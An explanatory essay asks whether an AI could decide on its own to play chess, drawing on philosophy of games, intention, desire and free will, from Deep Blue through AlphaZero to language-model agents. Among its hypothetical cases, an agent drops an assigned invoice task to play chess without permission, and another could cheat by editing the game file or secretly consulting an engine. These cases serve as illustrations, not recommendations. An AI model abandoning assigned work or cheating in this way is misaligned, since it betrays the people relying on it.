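# Whether an AI could decide on its own to play chess, and what evidence would show that one has

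## The claim that an AI cannot decide to play chess

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could decide on its own to play chess is a question about machine agency, or whether a machine can choose to take up an activity that nobody has started for it or asked it to do. Chess suits the question because machines' skill at it is no longer in doubt. Programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, but people built those programs to play chess and switched them on. One could ask the same question about writing poems, proving theorems or doing nothing, but chess is easy to recognize and rarely played by accident.

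Mike Loukides wrote in February 2022 that an AI can beat champions at chess or Go, "but it can't decide that it wants to play Chess or Go." He used games as an illustration in *Intelligence and Comprehension*, an essay on comprehension for the technology publisher O'Reilly. Google had a new language model, Gopher, with reading scores that supposedly came close to human ones, and Loukides doubted that such scores measured understanding. He proposed looking at responses instead, and counted a refusal as almost as good a sign of understanding as obedience. A child told "do your homework" may do it or refuse, but a dog does neither because it has no idea what homework is. He then argued that intelligence includes the ability to decide not to sit when someone says "sit", and that deciding takes will. On this view, a chess program of any strength lacks will because it only responds to inputs.

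In an earlier essay for the same publisher, *AI’s desire*, Loukides tried to imagine a computer that wants to play Go. He could easily imagine one that asks to play. AlphaGo, a champion Go program, could be connected to an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, and invite passers-by to a game. With a camera, it could greet them by name. But he could not imagine how a computer would want to play, or how it would decide between playing Go, looking at flowers and listening to music. A program could detect that it fails too often and put itself back into training, but he questioned whether it would practise for the sake of practising. He ended by wondering whether the failure lay in his own imagination or was a "fundamental limitation to what is buildable".

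By 2022, Loukides did not necessarily regard the absence of volition as a fundamental limitation, and he would not bet against somebody programming a simulation of it, "if not volition itself". He added that a language model could never choose to write an article, "at least with our current technology". With these qualifications, the claim that an AI cannot decide to play chess applies to the machines of 2022 and leaves open whether later ones could.

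### Possible, actual, detectable

The word "can't" in his sentence covers three questions: whether a machine that decides to play chess is possible, whether one exists, and how anyone could tell.

Whether an AI that decides to play chess is possible and whether one exists are separate questions. An aeroplane was possible in 1800, though nobody had one. Someone who holds that only a living body can want anything will deny the possibility without needing to inspect any machine. Whether such a machine exists depends on what people have built so far, so the answer can change over time. When Loukides wrote, he could say that a language model could supply a statement but not an action. Four years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent largely by what it does: it creates files, acts on the web and delegates tasks to other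 agents, "with little to no human oversight". Being able to do these things does not mean that an agent chooses its own activities, but it removes one reason for thinking that the question could not even arise.

The two essays are hard to reconcile on how to tell whether an AI has decided to play. In 2022 Loukides criticised language models because none had started a conversation unasked, which suggests that starting one would count in a machine's favour. Yet the AlphaGo with a loudspeaker starts conversations all day, and he doubted that it wanted anything because he could see how somebody would wire it up. An unprompted invitation therefore cannot be enough by itself. He needs a way to distinguish an invitation that a programmer put there from one that the machine came to make on its own, but he does not give one.

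### Some terms

A few technical words are needed to say where such an invitation might come from.

Loosely, a goal is whatever a system works towards. A final goal is one that the system pursues for its own sake. Winning may be a final goal for someone who plays chess for pleasure, but not for a hustler, who wants to win for the money.

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, to improve its outputs. In one kind of training, reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts and receives a reward, a number that scores each attempt. Designers use the reward to shape the system, but the resulting system may work towards a different goal. Bengio and colleagues list a failure of this kind, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly applies it to new situations.

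A large language model has learned from a great deal of text to produce text in reply to an input, called the prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything else, and the developer of an application usually writes it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends in its documentation *System prompts* that developers use it to give the model a role, rules and background information.

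An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. In current AI, it is usually a language model running inside a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and the signal to continue. For example, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that opened each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the model again whenever it stopped.

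If an agent of this sort opens a chess board, the cause may be its weights, its system prompt, a user's message, the scaffold, or some mixture of them. Older chess machines were simpler in this respect.

### Who wanted the chess played

Deep Blue was an IBM chess computer with 32 processors that evaluated 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5. Its makers decided that it would play chess. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, gives the team's goal as building a computer powerful enough to beat the best human player in the world. After Kasparov won a first match in 1996, the team hired more grandmasters as advisers, improved the evaluation of positions and arranged a rematch. *Deep Blue System Overview*, by the machine's designers Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, presents it as an attempt on one of the oldest "Grand Challenge" problems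 in computer science, which people had hoped to solve for decades before Deep Blue was built.

In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, published in the year of the rematch, Ford and Hayes (1997) concluded that Deep Blue was much more like a tool than an independent agent. They wrote that it had no agenda of its own and no purpose beyond the one it was designed for, and that it only found a good move in a given position. They put it in the same category as a scientific calculator. They suggested that one could even describe Kasparov's opponent as a human being who knew very little chess but did remarkably well by using Deep Blue to help choose his moves.

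Ford and Hayes did not conclude from this that the machine was stupid. They argued that if a dog were the second-best chess player in the world, everyone would agree that it was a very smart dog, even if it did not fully understand what a chess match was. They disagree about the word "intelligence" with Loukides, who makes will an ingredient of it, but both sides agree that a machine can play superbly and have no say in whether it plays.

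In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that skill at chess and temperament would arrive together. He thought any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a general intelligence, and as moody as people are. Asked for a game, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written when Deep Blue was in the news. He judged the prediction thoroughly disproved, since Deep Blue had no notion of poetry and could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" But Davis thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper, the power of a reasoner to step outside the game and look at it from above. Kasparov had used that power in 1996 to find the machine's weaknesses. Anyone considering whether to play at all would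 seem to need it too, and Deep Blue had no trace of it.

AlphaZero looks like a harder case because people often say that it taught itself. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced their system as one that "taught itself from scratch" to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. That is a fair description of how it acquired its skill. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue relied on rules and features that experts had worked out by hand.

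Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain the procedure. A neural network takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search uses these outputs to simulate continuations, and returns a better-informed set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules then fix the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Finally the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

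*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights from growing too big. After about four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, then the world-champion chess engine (a program that picks chess moves). During training, it also discovered on its own the twelve openings that human players use most.

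Silver and colleagues set AlphaZero's goal by choosing how *z* scores wins and losses. Had they scored a loss as +1 and a win as −1, the same self-teaching procedure would have produced a program that tries to lose. They also chose the games, and trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of the three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. The chess instance could not decide whether to play chess, switch to shogi or stop, because its only outputs are chess moves and a forecast of the result.

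### Four levels of choice

AlphaZero did not choose to play chess, but it does choose its moves. A typical position allows about thirty, and nobody tells it which one to select. It helps to sort choices by what is already fixed when the chooser begins.

The lowest level is the choice of a move. The game is already under way and the aim is to win, so the player only has to decide, for example, whether to open with the king's pawn or the queen's. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both operate at this level.

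An agent can also choose how to carry out an order. Suppose someone tells it to win an online chess game by midnight. The agent could calculate each move itself, look up openings in a database, or download Stockfish and copy its moves. The person might not like some of these methods, but it was still the person who decided that the agent would play chess.

The next level up is the choice of an activity, such as playing chess rather than writing a story, tidying some files or doing nothing. Loukides was asking about this level when he wondered how a computer would decide between Go, flowers and music, and in his 2022 sentence he denied that any machine makes such choices.

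The highest level is the choice of what to value. A player may decide to care more about playing beautifully than about winning, or may give up chess after concluding that it has taken too many evenings from their family. Such a player is revising the standards they use to compare activities. People sometimes do this, but they rarely choose the values they start with, and most chess players never chose to like chess.

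The same act can reflect choices at different levels. A professional who enters a tournament to pay the rent has chosen chess as a means, while an amateur who enters the same tournament for fun has chosen it as an activity. Placing a machine's game on this scale therefore requires knowing what people had fixed before the first move. Freedom at a lower level also doesn't imply freedom at a higher one, since an engine may be free to choose any legal move but unable to do anything other than play chess.

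### Five cases

Many arrangements could fall between Deep Blue and a machine that would prove Loukides wrong. Five imaginary but plausible examples show the range.

- Case A: a user opens a chess engine and clicks "new game". The engine replies to each of the user's moves with one of its own.
- Case B: a user asks an AI assistant, a language model that can talk about nearly anything, for a game of chess. The assistant agrees and proposes to take the black pieces.
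- Case C: a programmer writes a short program that draws a random number every minute and starts a game on a chess website whenever a certain number comes up. Nobody, the programmer included, can say when the next game will begin.
- Case D: someone gives an agent a computer, an internet connection and the message that it may do as it likes. Nothing in the message mentions games. After a while the agent opens a chess board and plays.
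- Case E: a company sets an agent to check invoices overnight. Halfway through the pile the agent stops, goes to a chess website and plays. No one had suggested chess, or a break.

Each case after the first removes something that a person supplied in the one before, though not always the same kind of thing. The assistant in B can produce the words "no, thank you", an alternative that the engine in A lacks. In C nobody requests a game, but the program has no such alternative and can only start a chess game or wait another minute. Loukides's AlphaGo with a loudspeaker is near this case, with a passer-by in place of the random number. The agent in D has many alternatives and no request for chess, only a general permission, and the agent in E lacks even that permission. The moves could be identical in all five games, so a record of the play would not be enough to tell the cases apart.

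## Playing chess and wanting to play it

In all five cases the machine makes legal chess moves, and it may win. Some philosophers deny that this amounts to playing chess. Others deny that a machine could want to play, even if it does play. These claims are separate, because a person can play without wanting to, as when hosts talk a guest into a game of bridge, and can want to play chess without finding an opponent.

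### What playing a game involves

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of playing a game. In *What Is a Game?* (1967) he started from the contrast with work, in which people look for the most efficient means to an end. Someone who merely wanted a small ball in a hole in the ground would carry it there and drop it in. A golfer stands several hundred yards away and hits it with a stick. Suits refined the idea in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), where the definition has four parts (his adjective "lusory" comes from *ludus*, Latin for game):

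- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a runner crossing a line ahead of the others.
- The lusory means are the ways of reaching that goal that the rules permit.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A runner may not cut across the infield, and a boxer may not shoot his opponent.
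- The lusory attitude is the player's knowing acceptance of those rules, just because accepting them makes the activity possible.

To play a game is to pursue the goal by the permitted means, under rules of this kind and with this attitude. Suits also defined it more briefly, and by his own account only approximately, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

Chess was a somewhat difficult case for Suits. Its goal seems to be winning, and nobody can win by breaking the rules, so it is hard to see what easier means the rules forbid. Suits answered that chess players also pursue an end distinct from winning, a position in which the opponent's king cannot escape. A player could reach such a position by sliding a knight along a diagonal, though that would not be chess. This description of the goal still depends on the rules, which determine when a king is trapped, but it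 leaves open how the pieces got there.

Suits separated three goals: reaching a particular position, winning (reaching it by permitted means) and playing, which is trying to win. He counted the wish to take part among the goals people have in life, like wealth and security, and not strictly as part of the game.

A dialogue explains the lusory attitude. Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, but a rule forbids him to go through B, although B is safe and on the quickest route. He obeys the rule but starts a petition against it. Jones, who is also going to C, refuses to sign. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there before Robinson does and without going through B. Only Jones is in a race, although an observer would see both travellers following the same rule.

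An engine such as Deep Blue meets about half of this definition. It steers towards positions in which the opponent's king is trapped, and it makes only legal moves. But it has no easier means to give up, because its search includes only legal moves, and nothing in it accepts the rules for the sake of having a game.

Suits also described three types of people who spoil games for others, listed in an essay in The Marginalian (2026). Triflers recognize the rules but not the goal, cheats recognize the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognize neither. AlphaZero looked like a trifler at the start of its training, when it made random legal moves, but a trifler, unlike AlphaZero, could have tried to win. An engine cannot be any of the three because it has no attitude toward the game.

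An agent that can use a computer, by contrast, might be able to edit the file that stores the position, or secretly consult a stronger engine. If it refrains, it has given up an easier means, as Suits requires. Its reason still matters, since an agent that refrains only because its system prompt forbids cheating resembles Smith. Suits illustrates how to tell the two attitudes apart with a man in a labyrinth whose friend arrives overhead in a helicopter. The man accepts a lift if he merely wants to be outside, but declines if he wants to find his way out through the labyrinth.

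Playing a game does not require enjoying it. Suits allowed that a player may hope for a cash prize. He also imagined a golfer, George, whose obsession has left his wife and six children destitute, but who still counts as playing golf.

### Deep Blue's symbols

Suits's players know what a king is, but John Searle denied that Deep Blue did. In April 1999, reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally, playing chess" and that nothing like that had happened inside the machine. Deep Blue's programmers used its symbols to represent pieces and moves, but Searle argued that the symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps without making any difference to the computer.

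Searle supported this with a version of his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them. In the chess version, a man who does not know the game sits in a locked room and receives symbols that describe chess positions but mean nothing to him. He looks them up in a book and passes out the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle inferred that no computer understands chess merely by running a chess program, since the man has run the same program.

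The example relies on a distinction between features that depend on observers and features that do not. A banknote's chemistry is the same whatever people think, but the note is money only because people treat it as money. For Searle, Deep Blue's electrical changes are independent of observers, like the note's chemistry, while its "beating the world champion" depends on them, like the note's status as money. He wrote that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers.

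Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month that the man is only the central processor, a small part of the system. He noted that he himself understood English although none of his neurons did. Searle answered that the man has no way of getting from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer has none either. Kurzweil was disputing that claim about the whole computer, so Searle's answer does little to settle the matter. Even John Haugeland, a philosopher who had his own reasons for doubting that computers could think, sided against Searle. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he called the man's ignorance "quite beside the point", because nobody had suggested that the processor would understand.

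Searle also limited his argument to programs. He denied that running one is enough for consciousness, but he saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicates the brain's power to cause it.

*humans can’t play chess* (1994), an online parody by someone who had written a chess program that learns, applies Searle's remark about the engineers to people. In the parody, evolution designed some clever learning algorithms, which sometimes get surprisingly good results, but this reflects "nothing on human achievement." The parody works against the view that a designed thing cannot play because it was designed, but it does not address Searle's point about meaning.

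Language models have renewed the debate over Searle's argument because they can explain checkmate at length, which Deep Blue could not do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that what words mean on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. If so, a model's explanation of checkmate is still only symbol manipulation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead examines whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures comparable to human understanding. Researchers can look for such structures, but Searle's conclusion would be the same whatever they found in a program.

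Daniel Dennett thought the contrast between Deep Blue and Kasparov was a mistake. In *Higher Games* (2007), an essay for MIT Technology Review, he described Kasparov's brain as, so far as anyone knows, "a massively parallel search engine" that is very good at ignoring unpromising lines. Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis in advance, but players, coaches and books had done the same for Kasparov. "After all," Dennett asked, "what do neurons know about chess?" He admitted that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, but argued that no one has described any other way it could, so the burden of proof falls on those who insist that a human plays in an entirely different way.

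Dennett allowed that the computers of 2007 differed from human players in not knowing when to accept a draw. They could not be bored or embarrassed, or worry about what other players thought of them. A player deciding whether to offer a draw or resign considers life outside the game, because life is short and there are more important things than chess. A programmer can imitate that decision with an arbitrary rule, or the machine's handlers can make it. So Dennett's computers play chess, but people decide whether they keep playing. For testing Loukides's claim, that matters more than whether the computers' search resembles Kasparov's.

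### Bowser, the dealer and the casino

The game designer Frank Lantz came to suspect that no existing AI can play a game, and an essay he wrote around 2024 tests the idea on examples. Bowser, the villain of *Super Mario Bros*, is part of the game, like the net in tennis, rather than someone playing it. The same seems true of Arcturus Mengsk, who commands the enemy forces in some missions of the strategy game *StarCraft 2*. But if a user chooses "Play vs AI" from the menu, most people would say that the software is playing. Lantz supposes that both opponents run the same code, in which case the two battles would differ only in the menu button the user pressed.

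His next examples come from blackjack:

- A card printed with the best strategy does not play blackjack, but a person who follows the card does.
- The dealer does not play. If she breaks the fixed procedure by mistake, the players can stop the game and have the error put right, as they would if the wind blew down a tennis net.
- The casino does play. It chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices the results, changes its strategy and can quit.

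Lantz also counts a dog playing fetch and a small child who barely understands the rules. He is unsure about people forced to play.

Lantz suggests that the players share an ability to see the game, which means picking it out from other things. The strategy card can in a sense distinguish a six from a seven, but it could never distinguish blackjack from gin rummy. Go programs are vastly better than the card but have the same limitation. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, kept losing to a simple trick that a mediocre amateur can use. To Lantz, its human team showed what playing looks like when they noticed the problem, cared about it and set about fixing it.

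The Go example supports Lantz's conclusion less strongly than he thinks. KataGo may repeat its mistake because nothing that happens in a match changes its weights. A person who couldn't form new memories might fall into the same trap every day and would still be playing. The requirement that a player can see the game is more convincing, and it distinguishes older machines from newer ones. AlphaZero's chess instance has no way to represent shogi, while the assistant in case B can tell chess from gin rummy, explain both and suggest either. Lantz thought that building an AI able to see the game was a tractable problem.

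He is more willing than Suits to say that the child is playing, since a child who doesn't understand the rules can hardly accept them knowingly, as Suits requires. But for both, whether someone is playing depends on their attitude towards the game as a whole, not on how good their moves are.

### Whether a machine can intend to play

An assistant may see chess as one activity among many and still have no wish to play it. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that a computer cannot even intend to. She used the word "agent" more strictly than computer scientists do, for a being that can form intentions, and *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) sets out her argument in three premises:

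1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions takes an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents.

Baker treated the first premise as a definition. For the second, she relied on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". A story illustrates why no name or description can replace the "I". J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Similarly, an agent that merely predicted that the program on a certain server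 would play chess would not yet intend to play, even if it was that program.

Baker gave two main reasons for the third premise. The first is that programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about someone to the thought "that is me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. The second is that a computer uses "I" as one more name for itself, so it can apply the word to the wrong machine. A woman who says "I have heartburn", by contrast, may be wrong about the heartburn but not about whose it is. Baker concluded that "a computer can never have a will of its own."

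Don Berkich's first objection, in *Machine Intentions* (2018), was that Baker's conclusion needs a stronger third premise. To show that computers *can't* act, she has to show that machines necessarily lack the first-person perspective, not just that present ones lack it.

Berkich objected mainly to the second premise, which he found too demanding even for people. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he fled from a sabre-toothed tiger, the tiger would probably eat him. Berkich preferred Donald Davidson's account of intention, on which an agent opens a chess website with the intention of playing if three things hold: it has a favourable attitude towards playing, it believes that opening the site will lead to playing, and the attitude and belief cause it to open the site in the right way. The condition "in the right way" excludes lucky accidents. Suppose a man who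 wants to go to England boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, and a hijacker happens to divert it to England. The man gets where he wanted to go, but he has not carried out his intention.

None of these conditions explicitly requires the agent to think "I shall". Baker could reply that the belief condition includes an implicit "I", since the agent must believe that it will itself be playing. Berkich answered that the agent only needs a belief that is in fact about itself, which requires it to represent itself but not to be self-conscious.

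Berkich also thought Baker's picture of programming was too narrow. He compared it to a toy car that follows a route set by notches on a plastic disk. Machines can sense their surroundings, learn by trial and error, and write further programs, so they act on information that no programmer gave them. The Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* received a destination from mission control, then mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich called this forming intentions "of the crudest sort", and he did not claim that any of it amounts to a first-person perspective. The rovers also chose only how to reach their destination, not whether to go there.

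Baker later softened her view. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one found in infants and animals. A dog that wants a bone and knows where it is can reason that it should dig there without having any concept of itself. If a dog can do that, lacking a self-concept is a poor reason to deny that a machine could intend to play chess, though it is a better reason to deny that a machine could resolve to become someone who no longer plays.

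### Caring, living and feeling

Davidson's account requires a favourable attitude, and many critics doubt that a machine is in favour of anything. Haugeland said that "computers don't give a damn", a line quoted in an Epoché Magazine essay on AI in health care (2023). In his interview with Pagondiotis, he connected caring with the ability to refuse. People, he argued, can choose whether to follow a rule they are given. A computer can interrupt one program for another with higher priority, but it cannot refuse the program with the highest priority. He called it absurd, "and even vile", to think that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is likewise obeying a higher-priority rule.

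This is more a strong reaction than an argument, and his example fits language models badly. A model can decline a user's request while the computer running it executes every instruction, just as a person can decline while each of their neurons follows the laws of chemistry. But Haugeland required more than refusal. His model was a scientist who cannot be indifferent when theory and observation conflict, and who must sometimes consider giving up the whole theory. Similarly, a chess player who cares is annoyed by a blunder even in a game she wins, and may one day have to admit that chess is not worth her time. A company can train a model to decline requests without giving it any care of this kind. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his view to language models and makes care a condition of understanding. If that is right, a machine that does not care about chess does not understand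 it, however well it plays.

Another argument that machines would not care starts from the needs of living things. A living thing has to keep acting to stay alive. Food and rest are good for it whatever anyone thinks, and its wants come from such needs. The essay in Epoché Magazine similarly argues that computers cannot understand that things run out, including lives. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from social practice, arguing that a language model has "no stake in the interaction" and no accountability for its words. Giving the machine a body would not be enough to answer this argument, because a robot arm can move pieces on a real board without anything being good or bad for it.

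Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because hardly anyone needs chess to stay alive, and George's golf only harmed his family. A defender can say that such wants still develop from bodily needs, through curiosity, rivalry or the pleasure of a skill. The disagreement is then about whether a want must originate that way, or whether a state that now functions the same way would also count as a want.

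A third requirement is feeling. Someone who wants a game of chess usually looks forward to it and gets restless without it, and one could argue that a state without any such feeling is not a want. Searle points out that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza. Similarly, a simulated craving need not be a craving. One objection is that a player who is asleep still wants to win tomorrow's tournament, so a want can exist without being felt. One reply is that the sleeper can feel it on waking, so wanting still requires the capacity for feeling.

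### Desire as a ranking that steers action

The main alternative, the functional view, defines a desire by what it does. On this view, to want something is to be in a state that ranks outcomes and works with beliefs about how to bring them about to steer action towards the higher-ranked ones. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended describing machines as having beliefs, intentions and wants.

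Decision theory has a simple formula for the idea. If *V*(*o*) is the value that a system places on an outcome *o*, and *P*(*o* | *a*) is how likely it takes that outcome to be if it does *a*, then the expected value of doing *a* is

*EV*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *V*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose that an agent values a game of chess at 10, a finished story at 7 and getting nothing done at 0. It is sure that it can finish the story, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the chess website will work. Chess then has an expected value of 8, and the agent goes to the website. If it learns that the site works only half the time, chess drops to 5 and it writes the story. Its belief has changed, but its desire, the 10, has not. Give it a reliable website and it will go back to chess.

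AlphaZero uses its estimate *v* to rank chess positions and guide its moves, so a functionalist can say that it wants to win. But the estimate ranks nothing outside the game, so even on this generous view AlphaZero has no desire to play. It has counterparts of the first two ends that Suits distinguished, but not of the third, the wish to take part.

Under a definition this broad, almost everything could count as having desires. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton address this problem by treating agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, they list seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having or acquiring goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this more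 or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. But a sponge larva swims towards light and finds a place to settle, and a robotic vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton do not include being alive on their list, and they see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as one remembers how limited they are.

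Chai and Railton treat AlphaZero as evidence that independence and learning can support each other, since the program improved as its developers removed human input. They note that an agent built on a language model, when asked to buy a cinema ticket, can decide for itself to check film reviews and show times, but that people still specify most of its goals and it is mainly free to choose sub-goals and plans. They regard this as a limit of current systems, not of agency in general, because humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their sub-goals.

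A reinforcement learner often has an explicit estimate of value that an engineer can read. A language model usually has no such number for "playing chess", so an observer has to infer how the model ranks chess from what it does. If the agent in case D opens a chess board once, it may rank chess highly, or it may have produced a likely continuation of a text about an AI with free time. Chai and Railton note that the same behaviour is consistent with many different preferences, and that people face the same problem when they infer one another's preferences. A single game rules out few of the possible explanations, while repeated choices under changed conditions rule out more.

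*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping words such as "desire" for carefully specified functional roles and denies that these models have unified intentions. For chess, the role might require an agent to choose the game over alternatives, look for another board if the first fails, and keep choosing chess even when playing earns the agent nothing. An agent that met these requirements would want to play chess in the functional sense, though Haugeland and Searle would say that something was still missing.

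### What an observer can see

Much of what these writers require shows in behaviour. An observer can check whether a machine makes legal moves and tries to trap the king. The observer can also leave an easier way to do this within reach and see whether the machine passes it up, then remove the instruction not to cheat and see whether it still does. Lantz's conditions can be checked just as well: whether the machine tells chess from other games, starts and quits, and notices a run of losses and changes something. Gordon Burghardt's criteria for recognizing play in animals also rely largely on what the animal does.

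The first-person perspective is harder to test for. Baker allowed that it might have necessary outward conditions, so a machine that kept confusing itself with another could fail a test. But she held that no list of such conditions could be sufficient, and a machine that always used "I" correctly would not prove her wrong. With Haugeland's caring, an observer can see whether an agent corrects its mistakes when nobody is checking, but not whether the mistakes matter to it. With having something at stake, an observer can find out whether a machine's continued operation depends on what it does. But no record of its behaviour settles whether its ending would be bad *for the machine*, because that is a question about value.

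Researchers currently have no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels enjoyment. A machine's own report is weak evidence, since Searle could program a computer to print "I am conscious", and language models have learned from many descriptions of people having fun. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current AI agents have experiences, but they add that very little is understood about experience or its physical basis. Researchers can probe a network in ways that they cannot probe a brain, and they might find a state that has some of the effects of enjoyment, such as making the machine more likely to play again after a good game. That would not settle whether the machine feels enjoyment. Similar bodies and upbringings help us judge what other people feel, but a machine doesn't share these with us.

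## How a machine that follows a program can make a choice

There is a short argument that no machine can decide anything, whatever one thinks about wanting. A program does what its code and its input make it do, so nothing is left for it to decide. Wyard, in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines*, makes this case against Deep Blue. Because the machine is digital, it is deterministic, which means that its state at one moment allows only one state at the next. One can therefore trace everything it does to a programmer, to its surroundings or to both. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

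1. A program's code and input fix its output.
2. The code and the input come from outside the program.
3. If outside sources fix everything that a thing does, it decides nothing.

Code and input fix a language model's output too, at least in principle, if the input includes the seed used for random sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. The same prompt can therefore lead to a chess game on one run and a short story on another. But the draw normally relies on software that uses the seed, a starting number, to generate a series of numbers that look random but are determined by the seed.

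It is less clear that the sources are all external. AlphaZero's weights came from games it played against itself, and an agent that keeps notes and later reads them gets part of its input from its own earlier activity. Wyard could answer that the chain of causes still ends outside the machine, with the people who wrote the training procedure and the first prompt. That is true, but one can trace a woman's evening at the chess club in the same way, to her genes, her parents and a chess set she got when she was seven, and few people would conclude that she did not decide to go.

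The argument therefore depends on its last premise. Compatibilists reject it, holding that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. McGinn, in *Freedom As Determination*, goes further and argues that freedom requires determinism, since people are free only if their earlier psychological states necessitate their choices. Suppose the woman would rather play chess than do anything else tonight and knows that the club is open, but nothing about her settles whether she goes. She might then stay at home for no reason, and it is hard to see how that would give her more control over what she does.

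Someone who rejects compatibilism can still say that no deterministic machine decides anything. But they must then say the same about people if human brains turn out to be deterministic, so the argument is not specific to machines.

How a program's code and input fix its output also matters. The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) base their account of free will on the fact that computation takes time, and they apply that account to a robot in a deterministic world. When a chess engine starts a ten-minute search, only one result is possible, but the engine doesn't have that result until it has done the search. Its comparison of moves is part of what causes the result.

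### McCarthy's chess program

John McCarthy made that comparison the whole of his theory. In a deterministic world, according to McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, an agent has a basic kind of free will if its actions come from a process with two parts. One part works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The other part finds the most preferred result and performs the action that leads to it. For two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in a situation *s*, he wrote the rule roughly as follows:

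*Choose*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂.

*Result*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that the agent expects after doing action *a* in situation *s*. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million. The facts about results alone leave both actions open, and adding his preference leaves only the first. The whole process is deterministic, but it requires representing an action that John will not take.

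An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), has "I can, but I won't" as its motto and defines "can" for a machine whose behaviour is fixed. The definition supposes that the wires carrying a part's output are cut and signals are fed into the rest of the system by hand. The part can do whatever some series of those signals would bring about. In one of McCarthy's examples, a component's state guarantees that it will add 2 to a counter that stands at 0. If its wire carried a 1 instead, the counter would show 1, so the component can set the counter to 1 but won't.

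A typical chess program lists the moves available in a position, tries each in turn to get a score, and plays the one with the highest score. Because it compares alternatives, McCarthy ascribed "a little free will" to it, and none to a car. He thought people had much more. A human player compares the consequences of moves in detail, not just their scores, and can think about the whole set of moves at once, for example by noticing that the opponent has few good ones left.

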